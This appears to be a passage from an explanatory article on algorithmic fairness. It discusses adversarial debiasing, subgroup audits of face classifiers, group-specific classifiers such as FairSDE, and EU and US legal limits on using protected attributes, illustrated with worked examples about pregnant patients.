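Adversarial debiasing could make unnamed subgroups harder to find. Once it has removed signs of pregnancy from the representation, pregnant women may no longer form a recognizable cluster, even if the model now fails to warn them. An auditor would do better to look for clusters in the original records, or in the representations of a model trained without the adversary, and then check the debiased model's errors in each cluster. This works only if the original data contain signs of pregnancy.

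### Auditing faces under different conditions

In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that appear when personal characteristics combine with the conditions of a photograph. They used three public datasets to audit models that classify faces as male or female. For two of the datasets, they combined attributes such as race and age with lighting and image quality, which they estimated from the pixels. For the third, CelebA, they used labels such as blur, eyeglasses and makeup.

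They then retrained the models in several ways and repeated the audit with the same groups. The table shows results for one of their two network designs. Group weighting gives rare groups more influence in training, while Group DRO concentrates on the groups with the highest errors. Each cell gives overall accuracy followed by accuracy for the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group weighting | Group DRO |
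|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% / 65.9% | 92.7% / 74.2% | 89.4% / 72.7% |
| FairFace | 92.8% / 71.7% | 92.5% / 74.3% | 90.0% / 71.0% |
| CelebA | 98.9% / 91.4% | 99.0% / 92.5% | 98.7% / 89.6% |

The largest gap was 26.4 points, on UTKFace. Lighting and image quality alone don't account for it, since accuracy under the worst single condition was 86.6%. Aslam and colleagues argue that an audit by race, age and gender would also have missed the gap, but they don't report the worst result from such an audit.

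The worst groups are probably small. For example, 29 correct answers out of 44 would give an accuracy of 65.9%. If the group had 44 people and the model's true accuracy for them were 92%, chance would almost never produce 15 or more errors, even in an audit of hundreds of groups. The failure is therefore likely to be real, but picking the worst of many small groups tends to make it look larger than it is.

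This also makes the improvements harder to judge, especially because the researchers used only one random seed. Group DRO had the smallest gap on UTKFace (16.7 points), but almost three points of the reduction came from lower overall accuracy. With the other network design, Group DRO worked best on UTKFace and a different method worked best on each of the other datasets, but no method removed the gaps entirely.

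The groups in this audit are hidden only in the sense that developers don't usually check them. Each one combines attributes that the dataset lists or that software can measure, and the audit leaves out groups too small for a reliable estimate. A photograph of a face gives no reliable sign of pregnancy, so pregnant women could never appear in the ranking of worst groups. To learn how well the models work for them, researchers would have to ask the people in the photographs whether they were pregnant.

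## Is it better to let the model use the attribute?

Adversarial debiasing hides gender from a model, but a developer can do the opposite and tell the model each person's gender. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Groups differ in ways that matter to the task.
2. Because of those differences, a model that ignores the attribute makes worse predictions for some groups.
3. A model that uses the attribute can do better for those groups without doing worse for others.
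4. What helps a group as a whole also helps the subgroups within it.

If all four are true, fairness can require a model to use gender. Men and women clearly differ in ways that matter for some medical tasks, such as deciding who needs a warning about a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on the type of model, the amount of data and the subgroup.

### Separate thresholds and separate classifiers

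The simplest way to use gender is to score everyone with the same model but set two thresholds, one for men and another for women. Suppose a blood reading below 13 is a sign of anemia in men, but only a reading below 12 is in women. Using both thresholds avoids the errors of a single threshold of 12.5, which would miss men with readings between 12.5 and 13 and cause false alarms for women with readings between 12 and 12.5.

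Developers can choose the thresholds for different purposes. Lipton and colleagues chose them to make decisions as accurate as possible at given acceptance rates. Hardt and colleagues chose them to satisfy a fairness measure such as equalized odds. Satisfying such a measure lowers accuracy in many cases, according to *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

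Separate thresholds can't change how a model ranks people within a group, and sometimes that ranking is wrong. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, which we restate in medical terms. Suppose a high reading on a test signals a disease in men, a low reading signals it in women, and half of each sex has the disease. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, has to give the reading the same weight for everyone. Even if it receives the patient's sex, it can't be right more than half the time for both men and women. A separate classifier for each sex could diagnose everyone correctly.

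In the worst case, using one linear classifier for two groups provably raises the error rate by at least 25 percentage points compared with using a separate one for each group. The same is true of decision trees of limited size. A tree of unlimited size doesn't have this problem, because it can learn a different rule for each group if it receives the attribute.

Their method trains several classifiers for each group, which give positive predictions to different numbers of people. It then picks one classifier per group to minimize a joint loss, which can count both errors and differences between groups. For two groups, one such loss is

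(1 − *w*) × sum of the two error rates + *w* × difference between them

where *w* is the weight on equality. Dwork and colleagues show that this formula can reward levelling down if *w* is above one half. Suppose the error rates are 10% and 20%, and a developer could make them equal only by raising the lower one to 20%. With *w* at 0.4, this would increase the loss from 0.22 to 0.24, so the method would reject it. With *w* at 0.6, the loss would fall from 0.18 to 0.16, so the method would accept it.

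They tested the method on 47 public datasets and found that it improved performance on many and reduced it on far fewer. They had no protected attributes for these data, so they used the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset instead. The results show that separate classifiers can work, but not how much real demographic groups would benefit.

### Fairness without harm

Separate classifiers can also make predictions worse, because each one learns from fewer people. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, argue that a model that treats groups differently should do so in each group's interest. Under their standard, most members of each group should prefer their own classifier to those for other groups and to a pooled model, which is trained on everyone and ignores group membership. Tan and colleagues use a simpler standard, under which no group's average error may be higher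 than with the pooled model.

Using the attribute doesn't guarantee that a model meets either standard. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) studied clinical prediction tasks and found that using group attributes often failed to improve predictions for some of the groups that supplied them. Sharing this data can even make a group's predictions less accurate. A developer can check for this by training one additional model.

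Tan and colleagues designed FairSDE to meet the no-harm standard on medical images. Like adversarial debiasing, it trains a second network to predict each patient's group from the representation, but it then trains the representation to make this prediction easier rather than harder.

1. The system learns representations that place patients with the same group and diagnosis close together, and keeps different groups and diagnoses apart.
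2. It trains a separate classifier for each group. Together with the representation, this forms the group's "expert".
3. It compares each expert with the pooled model on validation data, which come from patients left out of training.
4. It selects either the expert or the pooled model for each group.

The researchers tried two rules for the final step. The first was to use whichever model scores higher for each group. The second was to find a combination of models with a small gap between groups and high overall accuracy, excluding any that leaves a group worse off than the pooled model would. The second rule always has a solution, because using the pooled model for everyone meets that condition.

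FairSDE was tested on images of skin lesions, chest X-rays and eye scans for glaucoma. The table gives the prediction score for the worst-off group, on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1, averaged over three runs.

| Task and groups | Pooled model | Adversarial debiasing | Separate classifiers | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, by sex | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.835 |
| Skin cancer, by age | 0.751 | 0.729 | 0.737 | 0.760 |
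| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| Chest X-rays, by race | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.822 |
| Glaucoma, by sex | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.812 |
| Glaucoma, by race | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.786 |

FairSDE beat the pooled model in all six comparisons, but only by 0.004 to 0.009. On the glaucoma scans, the improvement was smaller than the typical variation between runs. The largest gap, between younger and older patients with skin lesions, fell only from 0.131 to 0.122. Adversarial debiasing lowered the average score for all patients in five of the six comparisons.

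Plain separate classifiers, which use the pooled model's representations, did much better than FairSDE on glaucoma and worse on skin cancer. Tan and colleagues attribute this to how balanced the data are. The glaucoma dataset has equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients and nearly equal numbers of men and women. When groups are large and balanced, plain separate classifiers may be the better choice.

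FairSDE isn't guaranteed to avoid harming new patients, because it chooses models by their results on validation data. In one glaucoma run, the rule that picks the higher-scoring model chose an expert that scored 0.837 for one sex on the test data, while the pooled model scored 0.838. The difference is trivial, but it could be larger if new patients differed more from those in the validation data.

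In another run, the rule that aims for a small gap gave one sex the pooled model, which scored 0.820, instead of the expert, which scored 0.831, because the expert would have widened the gap. The rule did no harm compared with the pooled model, but some patients got a worse model than they could have had, and no one else benefited.

### When is it still useful to remove the attribute?

If a difference between groups in the training data is misleading, a model that uses the attribute will learn a false pattern. Jones and colleagues proved that removing the attribute can't be both effective and harmless when new data resemble the training data. They also examined the case where the new data differ.

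They start by dividing the features of an image into those that the disease causes and those that the protected attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, the disease affects the appearance of the lesion, while the patient's race affects the color of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if skin color adds nothing to the prediction once the model has seen the lesion. Three kinds of difference between groups can break this condition:

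- **Presentation:** the disease looks different in one group, perhaps because doctors diagnose its members later.
- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group.
- **Annotation:** doctors label the same signs differently in different groups.

Whether a model should use the attribute depends on why the attribute is correlated with the outcome. A disease may be more common in men because of their physiology, or it may only appear so because the hospital has tested fewer women. An ordinary model learns to use the attribute in both cases.

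To test when removing the attribute helps, the researchers used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal images, with 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. To create each kind of bias, they took half of the positive cases in one group and either blurred the images, deleted the cases, or relabeled them as healthy. They then trained 660 ordinary, adversarial and class-conditional models and tested them on unaltered data.

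When the training data were also unaltered, adversarial removal never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and it often reduced it. This agrees with their proof. When the training data were biased, the results depended on two things:

- **The type of bias.** Removal helped most when the researchers had blurred the images. It did little good when they had deleted or relabeled cases.
- **How easily a network could detect the attribute in the images.** When detection was easy, removal tended to raise accuracy for the disadvantaged group without lowering it for the other. When detection was hard, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

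Jones and colleagues suggest that an attribute is hard to detect when its signs overlap with the signs of disease, so removing the attribute's signs also damages the signs of disease. The class-conditional models showed the same pattern.

The result for relabeled cases weakens the hope that hiding sex from the model can correct for doctors' past mistakes. Zheng and colleagues' results on lung scans seemed to support that hope, but they concerned the gap between men and women, whereas Jones and colleagues measured accuracy for each group.

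Removal may therefore be worth trying when a group's images look different for a reason that won't apply to new patients, and when the attribute is easy to detect. Developers can also choose it if they want equal rates of positive predictions as a goal in itself and accept a loss of accuracy. Removal might also help when training data are scarce, by preventing the model from learning irrelevant details about a group, but Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large modern datasets.

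A developer can't easily find out whether removal has worked, because this requires unbiased test data. As Jones and colleagues point out, a developer who had such data could train the model on that data instead. Their experiments used biases they had created, which may be simpler than real ones.

Hospital records usually make a patient's sex easy to detect, but removal would still erase the signs of pregnancy that the drug warning needs.

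### Does knowing gender help pregnant women?

Gender can help a model identify pregnant women even when their records don't mention pregnancy, if the records contain some other sign of it. Suppose that 240 patients report nausea at the hospital with 500 men and 500 women, 25 of whom are pregnant. The hospital knows from an earlier survey how many of those 240 are likely to be pregnant. As before, the model should warn anyone whose chance of being pregnant is above 10%.

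| Patients with nausea | Number | Pregnant | Chance of pregnancy | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if the model doesn't know their sex | 240 | 20 | 8.3% | No |
| Women | 120 | 20 | 16.7% | Yes |
| Men | 120 | 0 | 0% | No |

A model given each patient's sex warns 20 of the 25 pregnant women, while a model without it warns none. If the records contained no sign of pregnancy, knowing sex would help much less. The model given sex would estimate a 5% chance of pregnancy for every woman, which is too low for a warning. It would warn women only if missing a pregnancy were more than 19 times as bad as a needless warning, and it would then warn all 500.

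In hiring, letting the model use gender can harm pregnant women, because a model trained on biased past decisions could combine gender with recent absences from work to reject these applicants more reliably.

A rule designed for women in general can also be wrong for pregnant women. Suppose that in pregnancy only a blood reading below 11 is a sign of anemia. The women's threshold of 12 would cause false alarms for pregnant women with readings between 11 and 12. The single threshold of 12.5 would cause even more, so using gender helps them a little here. But using gender would make their results worse on a test where their healthy readings were closer to men's than to other women's.

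The no-harm standard can't detect this if we check accuracy only for men and women as whole groups. Suppose the pooled model is right about 400 of the 500 women, including 20 of the 25 who are pregnant. A classifier trained only on women is right about 430, including 12 of the 25. The new classifier passes because accuracy for women has risen from 80% to 86%, but accuracy for pregnant women has fallen from 80% to 48%. So the premise that what helps a group also helps its subgroups doesn't always hold.

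The hospital could apply the standard to pregnant women as a separate group, but it would have very little data. FairSDE chose between glaucoma models using 300 validation patients. If 2.5% of them had been pregnant, the choice of model for pregnant women would have depended on seven or eight people.

Dwork and colleagues' partial solution is to train a small group's classifier on everyone but give less weight to people outside the group. If each of the other 975 patients had a tenth of the weight of a pregnant woman, pregnant women would make up about 20% of the total weight instead of 2.5%. This works best when a classifier that is better for other patients also tends to be better for pregnant women. It could fail if pregnancy changes what a symptom or test result means. Dwork and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how far developers should subdivide groups.

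Gender is a crude proxy for pregnancy. The model warns 120 women because they have nausea, but 100 of them are not pregnant. A pregnant transgender man whose records list him as male would get no warning. The hospital could avoid most of these errors by asking patients whether they are pregnant and giving the model their answers.

### Legal and privacy limits

The law may forbid a developer from using an attribute even when the developer knows it would help. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid treating groups differently in certain tasks, such as hiring, even if the only difference is the weight given to each feature. In the United States, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests.

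European law also restricts the collection of some attributes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organizations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that gender and age are not special categories. Pregnancy would normally count as health data, so a company can collect gender more easily than the pregnancy data it needs to check for harm to pregnant women. It can ask for explicit consent, but van Bekkum points out that in many situations this consent would not be valid.

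The EU's AI Act created an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that develop them, and to other AI systems. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

One case shows why the extension matters. Dutch authorities told a dating app to correct its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but van Bekkum explains that the original exception did not apply because dating apps are not high-risk systems. Under the new article, such a company may process special categories of data to find and correct bias, if it meets the same conditions as everyone else:

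- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The organization limits re-use of the data and protects privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
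- It keeps a record of why it needed the data.

In January 2026, European data protection authorities had recommended keeping the exception strictly limited, the National Law Review reports. The exception lets organizations look for bias in systems that are not high-risk but doesn't require them to. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias. For many of these systems, including those used in hiring, the deadline has moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new regulation lets developers use the exception before then to prepare.

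These rules seem to suit adversarial debiasing better than separate classifiers. An adversary needs the protected attribute only during training, after which the developer can delete it, while a system such as FairSDE needs the group of every new patient. The exception covers finding and correcting bias, but it doesn't clearly extend to using someone's ethnicity or pregnancy in every decision. A hospital may be able to rely on separate rules for medical care, but an employer could not.

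Another way to protect privacy is to train separate classifiers without collecting the attribute. Cai, Khalili and Zhang do this in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025). Their method divides people into groups itself and aims to give each group a classifier that is more accurate for it than the alternatives. They report better fairness and accuracy than methods that had access to protected attributes. But the groups it finds may not match any that a developer is worried about. Pregnant women, for example, could be spread across several of them.

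Privacy rules can also make it harder to check the results for small groups. Once a company has deleted the data, it can't use them to test whether a later version of the model is worse for pregnant women. Van Bekkum adds that the original exception's requirement of strict necessity is a reason to use only a sample of the data where possible, and the new article keeps that exception's conditions. If the hospital used a random half of its patients, it would have results for only about 12 or 13 pregnant women.
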